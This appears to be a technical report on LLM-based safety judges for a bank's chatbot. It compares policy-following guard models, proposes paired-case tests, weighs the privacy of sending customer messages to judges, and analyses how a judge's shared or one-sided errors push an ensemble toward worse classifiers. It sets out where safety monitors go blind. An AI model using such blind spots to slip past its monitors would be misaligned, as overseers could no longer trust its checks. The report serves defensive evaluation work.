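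Two unrelated systems from 2026 are both called AdaGuard. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues built the first, described in *AdaGuard* (2026), at the bank Capital One. It checks a user's message against a list of policies and decides separately for each policy whether to reason before answering. The researchers took harm categories from public safety datasets and had language models write several policies for each, some with detailed exceptions. They used supervised training to teach a four-billion-parameter model the format, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to reason, comparing its verdicts with and without reasoning. The model earned 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lost 1.25 if reasoning made a correct one wrong.

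On 12,291 test messages with policies from categories kept out of training, this AdaGuard reached an F1 of 88.2. Gemma 4 26B, a larger general model without guard training, got 88.8, and gpt-oss-safeguard got 86.7. But the test is probably a weak check on custom policies, because the held-out categories cover familiar harms such as fraud, hate speech and self-harm. The researchers had sorted all the categories into 20 broad families and held out one from each, so related categories could stay in the training data. WildGuard, which uses a fixed definition of harm, scored 77.5 here and only 20.9 on DynaBench, so a guard can evidently do quite well on Capital One's test by recognising ordinary harm, without relying much on the policy.

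The other AdaGuard judges agents' actions. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University, trained it on 10,939 examples with policies of one to 100 rules. In some examples they changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy but kept the agent's log fixed, and in others they kept the policy and changed what the agent did. Supervised training was followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model earned full reward only for naming every broken rule and no others, and partial reward for a list that overlapped with the correct one.

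Feng and colleagues also ran several other judges on DynaBench and on their own test, AdaptiveSafety. About half the cases in each test are violations, so guessing would score around 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
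| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, fixed categories | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do much better on the test their own developers built. Jev did well on both datasets that Feng and colleagues report, without having been trained on either. The bank's policy would be new to all of these judges, so a score on a developer's own test probably overstates how well a judge would follow that policy.

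The examples in which only the policy changes are the most relevant to the bank's question, but Feng and colleagues don't score them separately, and a judge could do well overall while failing many of them. The policy changes also concern everyday operations, such as whether an agent may send a document, where safety training gives a model little reason to object to either answer.

### Supplying the policy without training

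*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges replies against a safety policy without training a model. The system searches the policy documents for the passages most relevant to a reply and gives them to two copies of a language model. One copy generates arguments that the reply breaks the policy, and the other generates arguments in the reply's defense, normally for two rounds. A third copy uses this debate to score the reply from 1 to 3 on breaches of the policy and from 1 to 3 on the practical threat of harm. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

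To test adaptation, the group replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and gave CourtGuard 100 edits to judge. It got 90 right, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard, while the underlying model with an ordinary prompt got 86. A difference of four edits could easily be due to chance. The group also tested CourtGuard on 33 cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with 31 of the results (93.9%). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's verdicts and reasoning rather than deciding each case first, which makes agreement more likely.

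Neither test requires the system to contradict its safety training. Vandalism on Wikipedia, much like the sports rule, is a new subject that the model has no strong tendency to judge safe or dangerous. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a policy that would contradict the training, in which a health company allows general wellness advice but forbids diagnoses. They use this policy only as an illustration.

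The default scoring could also misjudge these cases. A sensible investment recommendation might get 3 for breaking the bank's policy and 1 for practical threat, for a total of 4, which is borderline even though the policy forbids the reply. The charity's advice on drug combinations might get 1 for policy and 3 for practical threat, which also totals 4. Both organisations would need to drop the practical-threat score or give it less weight.

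### A test with paired cases

An organisation can check whether a judge follows its policy by testing it on cases where the policy and common sense disagree. For the bank, these would be harmless-looking replies that recommend an investment. For the charity, they would be replies about drugs that a general model tends to flag. The organisation's own reviewers should choose and label the cases, since they have the authority to say what the policy means.

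The bank could run the test like this:

1. Collect 60 such cases, and drop any on which two reviewers, working separately, disagree.
2. Write a second version of the policy that is identical except that it allows investment recommendations.
3. Have the judge label every case under both versions. The correct labels are opposites, and the judge passes a case only if it gets both right.
4. Add some near misses, such as a reply that explains what an index fund is without recommending one. These expose a judge that flags the whole topic.
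5. Repeat the test with the same wording, and then with the exceptions moved or the sentences restructured, to separate chance variation from sensitivity to wording.

Counting pairs gives a clearer result than counting labels. Here is how three imaginary judges would do on 60 cases, or 120 labels:

| Judge | Labels right | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same label under both versions | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0 of 60 |
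| Guesses at random | About 60 of 120 (50%) | About 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Follows the policy on 48 cases and ignores it on 12 | 108 of 120 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

The last judge fails to apply the bank's rule in one case out of five, despite its 90% score. Even a judge that fails 5% of such cases would pass all 60 about one time in twenty, so a bank that needs more certainty has to write more cases.

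If a judge fails, the bank can replace "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral class labels, add examples of the disputed rule to the prompt, or try another judge, and then repeat the test on new cases. The bank shouldn't rely on a result obtained with someone else's policy. When Weng and colleagues repeated their study with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least to the most affected by rewording among the four cheaper judges. If a judge keeps failing on one rule, the bank may still be able to use it for the others and have the compliance team label the cases covered by the failed rule.

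## Privacy when a judge or a reviewer reads user data

Ghosh and colleagues give privacy as their first reason for preferring human reviewers to automated judges. But a human reviewer also reads the customer's message, and some customers would rather have a machine read it. Which option exposes customers more depends on how much of the conversation the reviewer or judge receives and what happens to that copy.

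### What a label request contains

Suppose the customer who asked how people get around the daily transfer limit had written, two messages earlier, "I'm buying 14 Mill Lane and the solicitor needs the deposit by Friday." The question alone contains no personal information. The earlier message reveals an address and a large purchase, but it is also the best evidence that the question is innocent.

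A request to label this case could include the question, the chatbot's reply, the earlier messages and details about the customer, such as their age and any past warnings. An LLM judge also needs the bank's safety policy with every request. If the policy lists the payment patterns the bank treats as signs of fraud, a leaked copy would help fraudsters. Adding past decisions to the prompt as examples is a further risk, because one customer's words then go out with every later request.

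The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, covers this choice in *How do we ensure data minimisation in our content moderation?* If the content alone is enough for an accurate decision, a service must not use other personal information. It may use a person's earlier posts or record of violations if it needs them and has no less intrusive option. The ICO suggests that services show moderators only the content at first, let them apply for more, and log what they open. The bank could likewise send an automated judge only the question at first, and add earlier messages only if the judge's probability of a violation falls between, say, 30% and 70%.

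This guidance is for services that moderate users' posts, and it is under review after a change in UK law, according to the ICO's *Content moderation and data protection* (2024). But data minimisation is a general principle of both the EU and UK GDPR, so it also applies to a bank's chatbot.

### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | Who can read the item | How long a copy lasts | Main duties under the GDPR |
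|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's compliance staff | Reviewers and administrators of the review tool | Set by the bank | A lawful basis, security, and no more data or time than necessary |
| A contractor | The contractor's reviewers, sometimes abroad | Set by the contract | The same, plus a processing contract and safeguards for transfers abroad |
| An outside company's judge | Usually nobody, but approved staff in some cases | From no storage to 30 days, or up to two years if flagged | The same as for a contractor |
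| A judge on the bank's own machines | Engineers with access to the logs | Set by the bank | The same as for compliance staff |

Article 5 of the GDPR lets the bank keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed number of days, but the bank must be able to justify the period it chooses. Article 28 requires a contract with any outside processor. The processor must follow the bank's documented instructions and delete or return the data when the service ends. The bank remains responsible for choosing a suitable processor. If the bank runs the judge in-house, no new recipient gets the data, but the bank still needs a lawful basis for using customers' messages to improve its classifiers.

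Some of these rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection law. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the current law still applies.

### When contractors read private chats

*Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot in order to improve it. They saw real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and users had also sent selfies and explicit photos. The workers said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Meta replied that it deliberately limits what contractors see and has rules for handling it, but that some personalisation projects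 allow access to personal information.

Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive Siri recordings, and that thousands of Amazon workers around the world were transcribing Alexa clips. More recently, workers at Sama, a Kenyan firm that labelled data for Meta, complained of having to watch explicit footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

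The reports show that human review can expose intimate material to strangers whom users never expected to read it. They don't show how often such material came up, and none of these workers was checking a bank's chatbot against a safety policy.

### What the providers' terms allow

An outside judge normally labels an item without anyone reading it, but the provider may store a copy. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. It doesn't train models on this data unless the customer opts in. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use the general models without storage. OpenAI's moderation service stores nothing, but it uses fixed categories and can't apply the bank's policy.

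Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't store conversations by default for most of its models, according to *API and data retention*. But it keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that no employee can read this data by default, that a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

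If Anthropic's own safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has a no-storage agreement. *How long do you store my organization's data?* adds that Anthropic may keep the safety scores for seven years. These exceptions matter more to a bank buying a safety judge than to most customers. The judge routinely receives attempted fraud, threats and messages about suicide, so a provider's filters will probably flag more of its traffic than usual.

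OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor for misuse without holding customers' text. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previews a system that checks related requests automatically while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff learn the type of risk but can't read the messages. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud, with a gradual release from autumn 2026.

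Feedback isn't urgent, so the bank might send its messages in overnight batches, but Anthropic stores batches for 29 days and OpenAI stores them until the customer deletes them. OpenAI can store a British bank's data in the UK but doesn't guarantee to process it there, whereas its European region offers both storage and processing. The regional service needs prior approval and adds 10% to the price of recent models, which would raise the cost of 1,000 GPT-6 Astra labels from about $12.18 to $13.40.

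Free services can offer much less privacy. Under an April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read what users of the unpaid tier submit. Google first disconnects the text from the user's account, and it tells users not to submit confidential or personal information. An engineer who tested an automated judge on the unpaid tier with real customer messages might therefore expose them to human reviewers too.

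The privacy objection to automated judges holds only in some cases. The bank's compliance staff can probably see customers' accounts already, so having them read 500 messages adds less exposure than sending 20,000 messages a day to another company. For a social network that would otherwise use contractors, an outside judge that stores nothing is probably the more private choice. A judge on the bank's own machines avoids both kinds of outside reader. Its main drawback is accuracy, since the smaller models that are cheap to run in-house tend to make more mistakes.

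### What redaction can and can't hide

A company can remove personal details before a message leaves its systems. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage filter for employees' prompts. The filter uses fixed patterns to catch items such as card numbers, a language model trained to recognise names to look for less regular details, and a comparison with internal documents to catch project names. It blocks the riskiest prompts, asks the employee to confirm doubtful ones, and replaces low-risk details with placeholders.

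In a test on artificial data, the filter missed 18 of 60 prompts containing personal information. Fixed patterns alone missed 20, so the filter's other parts helped very little. On a second test set, which included business secrets, it flagged 79% of the harmless prompts and missed nearly a third of the sensitive ones. These results don't match the paper's summary, which reports 87% of sensitive prompts caught and no leaks from the complete system.

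Even perfect redaction can remove the evidence that a judge needs. Suppose the bank's policy forbids the chatbot to reveal a private person's address, and the chatbot writes two replies:

- "Margaret Hill is at 14 Mill Lane, Otley."
- "The Financial Ombudsman Service is at Exchange Tower, London."

Redaction can remove the details a judge needs to apply a rule. Suppose one response gives a private person's home address and another gives a public official's office address. Only the first breaks a rule against sharing private people's home addresses, but after redaction both read "[NAME] is at [ADDRESS]". More detailed placeholders, such as [PRIVATE PERSON] and [HOME ADDRESS], would keep the distinction, but the redaction software would then have to determine who is a private person, which is most of the judge's task. Similarly, a judge can't tell that four payments of £3,000 exceed a £10,000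 limit if the redacted text reads "four payments of [AMOUNT]".

Replacing details with consistent false ones works better for some rules. If Margaret Hill becomes Susan Park throughout a conversation, the judge can still follow who said what. But this doesn't hide an unusual story, and a neighbour might recognise someone from their combination of job, illness and village. If the bank can reverse the replacements, the text also remains personal data for the bank. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for this kind of replacement.

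### Can a model tell which messages are private?

The bank could have a local model rate how private each message is, then send only the harmless ones to an outside judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025) tested how well such ratings match people's. Thirteen language models and 677 people rated 250 texts from sources such as medical questions, work emails and restaurant reviews on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each text received about 55 human ratings.

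The human raters agreed only weakly about privacy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some looked for names and places, while others judged by the topic or by how embarrassed the writer would be. One person rated any text harmless if it didn't identify its writer. The larger models came close to the average human rating, but they matched individual raters only about as well as the raters matched each other. A model that predicts the average rating therefore gives little protection to a customer who is more private than average.

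Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that language models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, but their detailed results suggest that this is mainly true of small models. The average human rating was 2.4, compared with 2.3 for the seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 3.2 for the four open models with one to four billion parameters. However, most of the closed models also rated mental-health posts above the human average.

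Two larger open models, with 12 and 70 billion parameters, came close to the closed ones. The bank could run either itself, so it wouldn't have to send messages to another company to check them for privacy. It should set a low threshold for rating a message as private, because flagging too many only creates more work for the compliance team, while missing one can send someone's medical history outside the bank.

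### What the learned weights reveal

The text of a message may be deleted after 30 days, but its effect on the system lasts longer. That effect is tiny in the bank's ensemble, which stores three expert weights and lowers some of them by about 5% with each label. Someone who saw the weights just before and after one message could work out which classifiers had erred, but couldn't recover any of the message's text.

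A language model trained on users' messages can memorize passages from them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2 by sampling its output, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document. A bank that fine-tunes its own judge on customers' messages takes on some of this risk. Reinforcement learning from the judge's scores probably carries less risk, because the model is trained on its own responses, but those responses may repeat what a customer wrote.

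The difference also matters when a customer asks the bank to erase their data. If the bank recorded each classifier's loss on that customer's message, it can multiply each weight by exp(η × loss) and get exactly the weights it would have had without the label. Removing one message's influence from a neural network usually requires retraining it.

### Differential privacy for expert weights

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one example can affect what an algorithm reveals. Gonen, Hazan and Moran (2019), in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, give the standard definition. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one example. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set F of possible outputs,

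Pr[A(S) ∈ F] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(S′) ∈ F]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one customer's message can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely.

Deterministic rules can't meet this standard unless they ignore the data, so private algorithms add randomness. One common method, the *exponential mechanism*, chooses option j with probability proportional to

exp(−ε × Lⱼ / 2Δ)

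where Lⱼ is the option's total loss and Δ (delta) is the most that one example can change it. The AEGIS update already does this. It draws expert j with probability proportional to exp(−η × Lⱼ), and with losses between 0 and 1, Δ is 1. The two formulas are identical when ε = 2η, so at a learning rate of 0.05 each draw costs ε = 0.1. The factor of two arises because changing one message can raise the drawn expert's weight by a factor of exp(η) and also lower the sum of all the weights by the same factor.

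This guarantee protects a single message. Gonen and colleagues also state a rule for groups of examples, under which the bound on privacy loss is ten times as high for a customer who sent ten of the labelled messages.

The costs add up over repeated draws. By simple addition, 1,000 draws cost 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The advanced composition theorem gives a lower total if the guarantee may fail by a small additional probability, written as a lower-case δ. For k draws,

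total ε = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

With k = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, this gives 15.2 + 10.5, or about 26. That is far better than 100 but still almost worthless as a guarantee, because exp(26) is about 200 billion. Both totals are worst-case limits, though, and an observer could probably learn much less from the draws.

The bank can avoid most of this privacy loss by drawing only once. Suppose reviewers label 500 messages without affecting live decisions, and the bank then draws one classifier from the final weights to handle the next 20,000. The total privacy loss is ε = 0.1. If the bank accepts ε = 1, it can raise the learning rate to 0.5. A classifier that made ten fewer mistakes than another would then have 148 times its weight, compared with 1.65 times at the old rate, so privacy would hardly affect the choice. The bank would have to keep the exact weights secret. It would also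 have to draw at random, because picking the classifier with the largest weight would void the guarantee. When the top weights are close, one message could change which classifier is picked.

A system that draws an expert again for every message needs a different method. It can add random noise to a running total of each expert's losses and base all its draws on the noisy totals. The draws then cause no privacy loss beyond that of the noisy totals. To limit the noise, the system builds each total from blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 messages and so on, so that each message enters only about log₂ T blocks in a stream of T messages.

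For three experts and a total ε of 1, the noise in each running total has a standard deviation of up to about 130 mistakes over 1,000 messages and 370 over a million. Two classifiers whose error rates differ by two percentage points would be 20 mistakes apart after 1,000 messages and 20,000 after a million. The noise would therefore obscure the difference in a short stream but have little effect in a long one.

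Agarwal and Singh proved a general version of this in *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning* (2017). With K experts, regret stays of order √(T log K), plus a privacy term that is proportional to 1/ε, rises with K and grows only slowly with T. In *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (2023), Asi, Feldman and colleagues found better algorithms for very large sets of experts and proved that privacy can add much more regret when an opponent adapts to the algorithm's decisions than when the cases are fixed in advance. People who attack chatbots do adapt, but with only three experts the extra regret is limited.

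In the other direction, Gonen and colleagues show that an efficient learner with pure differential privacy (δ = 0) can be turned into an efficient online learner, provided some rule in the class being learned fits every label. Their method runs the private learner repeatedly on dummy data to create a pool of experts, then uses exponential weights to choose among them. The method doesn't make the online learner private, so the bank would still need one of the other methods to protect its customers' messages.

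## What judge errors do to the weights of an ensemble

The AEGIS update lowers an expert's weight whenever the expert disagrees with the feedback label, whether or not that label is right. Gonen and colleagues call the feedback "the true label" in describing the same algorithm, but the regret bound holds for any sequence of labels. If an LLM judge supplies the labels, the bound guarantees only that the ensemble will do nearly as well as the expert that agrees most with the judge, which may not be the most accurate expert.

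A message has only two possible labels, so an expert and the judge disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same label and the expert's loss is 0. This gives

disagreement = expert's error rate + judge's error rate − 2 × share of cases on which both are wrong

The first two terms each include the cases where both are wrong, so the formula subtracts those cases twice. If the judge's disagreement rate is g higher with expert B than with expert A, A's weight after T labels will typically be about exp(η × g × T) times B's.

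### Mistakes that fall at random

Suppose the judge errs on a share r of cases, and its mistakes have nothing to do with what the case is about or which experts get it wrong. An expert with error rate e is then wrong together with the judge on e × r of the cases, and the formula becomes

disagreement = r + (1 − 2r) × e

The judge adds the same r to every expert's rate and shrinks the differences between experts by a factor of 1 − 2r. As long as r is below one half, the experts stay in the right order. Here are two classifiers at a learning rate of 0.05:

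| | Perfect labels | Judge wrong on 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with A, which errs on 10% | 10% | 26% |
| Disagreement with B, which errs on 15% | 15% | 29% |
| Gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Labels until A has ten times B's weight | 921 | 1,535 |

The last row is ln 10 divided by the learning rate and the gap.

The table slightly understates the effect of judge errors because it leaves out chance. Wrong labels don't change how often A and B differ from each other, so the random variation in the gap between them stays as large as before while the expected gap shrinks. If A and B err independently, the chance that B is ahead after 500 labels rises from under 1% to about 7%. Matching the reliability of perfect labels takes 1 / (1 − 2r)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at r = 0.2.

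Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, proved a general version of this. When flips are random and occur at a constant rate r, the bound on true regret grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2r). The algorithm doesn't need to know r, and no algorithm can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. For the bank's three classifiers and 10,000 messages, the bound rises from 148 extra mistakes to 247.

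This helps the case for automated judges. If their mistakes were random, the bank could compensate by buying about three times as many labels, which would cost almost nothing at current prices.

### Mistakes that the judge shares with an expert

Now suppose the judge errs on only 10% of cases. Expert A errs on 8%, independently of the judge. Expert B errs on 12%, and on two thirds of those cases the judge makes the same mistake. Per 1,000 messages:

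| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, judge right | 72 | 40 |
| Expert right, judge wrong | 92 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 80 |
| True errors | 80 | 120 |
| Disagreements with the judge | 164 | 60 |

A is the better classifier, but the judge disagrees with it almost three times as often as with B. After 1,000 labels at a learning rate of 0.05, B's weight is exp(0.05 × 104), or about 181 times A's. The ensemble then follows B nearly all the time and makes four more true errors per 100 messages than A would. Collecting more labels makes this worse, and after 2,000 the ratio is about 33,000 to 1.

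The bank's dashboard would show B as 94% accurate and A as 83.6%, because it measures both against the judge. B's true accuracy is 88% and A's is 92%. After 500 labels, B's weight would already be 13 times A's. If the bank stopped there, it would probably choose B to moderate the next 20,000 messages alone, and B would make about 800 more mistakes on them than A would.

The figures for B are invented, but overlaps of this size exist. Kim and colleagues found two language models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of a set of multiple-choice questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. No public information links the two models. If one had graded the other, it would have marked wrong answers as correct on more than a fifth of the questions.

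Resler and Mansour also studied feedback whose noise varies between experts by amounts the algorithm can't observe. They proved that regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average gap between the algorithm and the best expert doesn't shrink. In their proof, one of two experts is clearly better, but the noise makes them look identical.

### When the wrong expert comes first

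The judge's own error rate appears in every expert's disagreement rate, so it cancels out when the bank compares two experts. A worse expert B overtakes a better expert A when

(share both B and the judge get wrong) − (share both A and the judge get wrong) > ½ × (B's error rate − A's error rate)

In the example, the left side is 7.2 points and the right side is 2. But an expert can't share more mistakes than the judge makes, so a judge that errs on a share r of cases can reverse only gaps smaller than 2r. To be sure of ranking a 10% classifier above a 12% one, the bank would need a judge that errs on less than 1% of cases, and neither automated judges nor single human reviewers usually do that well.

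When two experts have similar error rates, even modest overlap between their errors and the judge's can make the worse one look as good as the better one. Kohli measured average error correlations of 0.44 within model families and 0.39 across them. Suppose a judge that errs on 10% of cases has a correlation of 0.44 with the 12% classifier and 0.39 with the 10% classifier. It then disagrees with them on 11.02% and 10.98% of cases, so they look almost equally good. Correlations for individual pairs in Kohli's study ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If a classifier that errs on 20% of cases had a correlation of 0.60 with the judge, and one that errs on 10% had a correlation of 0.16, the worse classifier would rank higher. Kohli's judges were answering questions about logic, not safety, so a bank's own correlations could be higher or lower.

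The same issue arises when people rank judges against imperfect human ratings. A lemma in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives conditions under which the raters' mistakes don't change the ranking. The simulated judges in that paper met the conditions because their errors were independent of the raters' errors, which isn't guaranteed for real judges and experts.

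A judge can also favour the wrong expert if its errors are mostly of one kind. Suppose the bank's judge catches only 14% of violations and flags 1% of safe messages, as Qwen3-Next did on Wang and Gao's agent logs, and that 5% of messages are violations. The judge would be almost 95% accurate. Expert A misses 10% of violations and flags 2% of safe messages, so its true error rate is 2.4%. Expert B passes every message, so its error rate is 5%. The judge disagrees with A on 6.8% of messages and with B on 1.7%, and after 1,000 labels B's weight is about 13 times A's. In general, any judge that misses more than half of the violations rewards experts for missing them too.

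A judge that misapplies the bank's ban on investment recommendations will pass most replies that contain them. Suppose 300 of 10,000 replies break the rule, and a judge passes all 300 but labels the rest correctly. Classifier A follows the rule and errs on 8% of the other replies, while classifier B ignores the rule and errs on 10% of the others.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 9,700 other replies | 776 | 970 |
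| Errors on the 300 investment recommendations | 0 | 300 |
| True errors | 776 | 1,270 |
| Errors as the judge counts them | 1,076 | 970 |

B is worse at both jobs, yet it finishes with about 200 times A's weight. The judge is 97% accurate overall, so a general benchmark would show the bank little sign of the problem. B ends up with more weight than A whenever the cases under the misread rule outnumber the extra ordinary mistakes that B makes. Here there are 300 such cases and 194 extra mistakes.

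Sometimes the policy allows either label. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that sees one acceptable label per case but doesn't learn whether its own answer was acceptable too. The paper shows that true regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even with only three candidate rules. If the bank accepted either label on 13% of messages, the share marked "Needs Caution" in the AEGIS data, and its judge always chose "unsafe" for them, a permissive classifier would start 13 points behind a strict one even though its answers on those messages were acceptable. The bank could let the judge answer "either" and give every expert a loss of zero on those cases.

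### The AEGIS trial

Ghosh and colleagues' experiment does not settle how much these errors matter in practice. They fed their algorithm prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset one at a time, hid the dataset's labels from it, and used GPT-4 to supply the feedback. They ran the ordinary update at a learning rate of 0.05 and a perturbed version at a tuned rate of 0.26, averaging the perturbed results over 20 runs. Both versions approached the performance of the best expert.

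"Best" here means best according to GPT-4. The trial had no second arm with human feedback, so it can't show what was lost by using GPT-4 instead of people, or whether both would have led to the same choice. Adding that arm would have taken little extra work, because the dataset already contains labels. By those labels, the permissive version of Llama Guard was the best of the three experts, and the 43-billion-parameter model came second with an F1 score of 0.71.

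Ghosh and colleagues also report results on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts about severe harms, which give some reason to doubt that GPT-4 was a better judge than the experts it graded. GPT-4 scored 89% there, while the three experts scored 97%, 98% and 100%. If GPT-4 had supplied the feedback on that set, it would have disagreed with the perfect expert 11 times. If it also made every mistake the other two experts made, it would have disagreed with the 98% expert 9 times and the 97% expert 8 times, so the three would have been ranked in reverse order. If it made none of their mistakes, the ranking would have been correct. The published scores don't show how many mistakes were shared, and a test this small, with a 2023 judge, is weak evidence about current models.

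The perturbed version has a further problem. Ghosh and colleagues describe the perturbation as a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, but the formula they print is

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss) + exp(−exp(−1/η))

The added term is not random. At η = 0.26, it equals 0.98 for every expert in every round. Their code may have drawn random values anyway, but the printed formula gives a rather different algorithm, in which each weight settles, on average, at a level inversely proportional to the expert's disagreement rate. With disagreement rates of 8% and 12%, the better expert's share of the draws levels off at about 60%. But no expert's weight can fall so low that it takes thousands of rounds to recover.

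Later work also assumes good feedback. The algorithms in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) choose a language model for each prompt and receive feedback on only a small share of the prompts. The paper assumes that this feedback, which may come from a stronger LLM, is as good as human feedback. In the dataset used for its experiments, GPT-4 judged the answers, and two versions of GPT-4 had the highest win rates of the six models listed, 32% and 20%. They may well have been the best models, but a judge that shares their mistakes would also have favoured them. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge separately against known correct answers. The disagreement formula supports that advice, because the share of cases that both the expert and the judge get wrong differs from expert to expert.

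### A limited number of bad labels

The theory is more encouraging when bad feedback is a temporary fault. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, assume that the experts' true losses follow a fixed pattern but that an opponent can tamper with the feedback. They measure the tampering by a total, C. With right-or-wrong labels, a wrong label flips every expert's loss at once, so C is simply the number of wrong labels. If the best expert beats the next one by a margin of Δ and the learning rate is Δ/2, the expected true regret is at most

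4 × (ln K) / Δ + 4C

The limit on extra mistakes doesn't grow with the length of the stream. For the bank's three classifiers, with a margin of five points and a software fault that produces 50 wrong labels, it is 88 + 200 = 288. Some number of extra mistakes proportional to C is unavoidable. If the opponent makes a perfect expert and a useless one look the same for the first C rounds, any algorithm has to guess between them, and it will be wrong about half the time.

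A judge with a steady error rate doesn't fit this description, because C keeps growing. At a 10% error rate, 10,000 messages produce 1,000 wrong labels, and the bound then allows more than 4,000 extra mistakes. The shared-error example above adds only about 400, so the bound is true but of almost no use to the bank. Research still relies on such budgets, for example in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026). They suit temporary problems, such as an outage, an attack or a bad week, better than a permanent blind spot.

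*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a bound that grows only with the square root of C, but it counts regret by the corrupted losses. Ito explains that this is the right measure when the experts' predictions are themselves corrupted. When only the learner's view of the losses is wrong, as with a mistaken judge, regret should be counted by the true losses. The two kinds of regret can differ by as much as 2C, and Amir and colleagues' result is already the best possible for true regret, up to constants. A company that treats Ito's bound as a guarantee about real mistakes would be far too optimistic.

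**Bad labels at the start.** The system can apply the shrinking learning rate that Ghosh and colleagues mention as an option in two ways. It can multiply each expert's total loss by the current rate, or it can multiply the previous weight by a new factor each round, as the printed AEGIS algorithm does. The two methods are identical when the rate is fixed. When the rate shrinks, the second method still counts early labels at the higher rate that applied when they arrived. For three experts, the suggested rate is 2.96 for the first label and 0.03 for the ten-thousandth, so the first label counts 100 times as much under this method.

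Amir and colleagues show that this makes the second method, which updates round by round, much more fragile. Its regret after early corruption can reach the order of C/Δ instead of C. In their simulations, it did slightly better than the first method with clean feedback and much worse with corrupted feedback. Suppose each of the first 100 labels wrongly penalises A and spares B, and that A is really five points better. A catches up after about 2,000 further correct labels if the system uses total losses, but needs about 38,000 if it updates round by round. A company that wants a shrinking rate is therefore better off storing total losses, which is no harder.

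### Recovering after bad feedback

In the earlier example, B has 104 fewer losses than A after 1,000 labels from the biased judge. If the bank then switches to perfectly correct labels, the gap shrinks by four losses per 100 messages, so A needs 2,600 correct labels to catch up. If the biased judge had supplied 10,000 labels, A would need 26,000.

One remedy is to discount old losses. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, do this for data streams such as network traffic, where the experts are copies of one model supplied with different sets of past examples. Part of their system judges experts on the latest batch alone, and another part multiplies the running loss by 0.9 before adding each new batch:

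discounted loss = 0.9 × previous discounted loss + new loss

This gives a memory of about ten batches. It also limits how far the system can fall behind its baseline at any point in the stream. The baseline uses only recent examples. On 29 real streams, the method had the highest average accuracy of those compared and beat the baseline on 24. All of this assumed that labels were correct and arrived one batch late.

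Another remedy, Fixed-Share, takes a small fraction of each expert's weight after every round and divides the total equally among all experts. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) describes this as the standard method when the best expert changes. An expert that has lost most of its weight still keeps a little, so it can regain weight quickly.

The table compares these methods on the same two experts, with a memory of 1,000 labels for discounting and a shared fraction of 0.1% for Fixed-Share. The figures are approximate averages.

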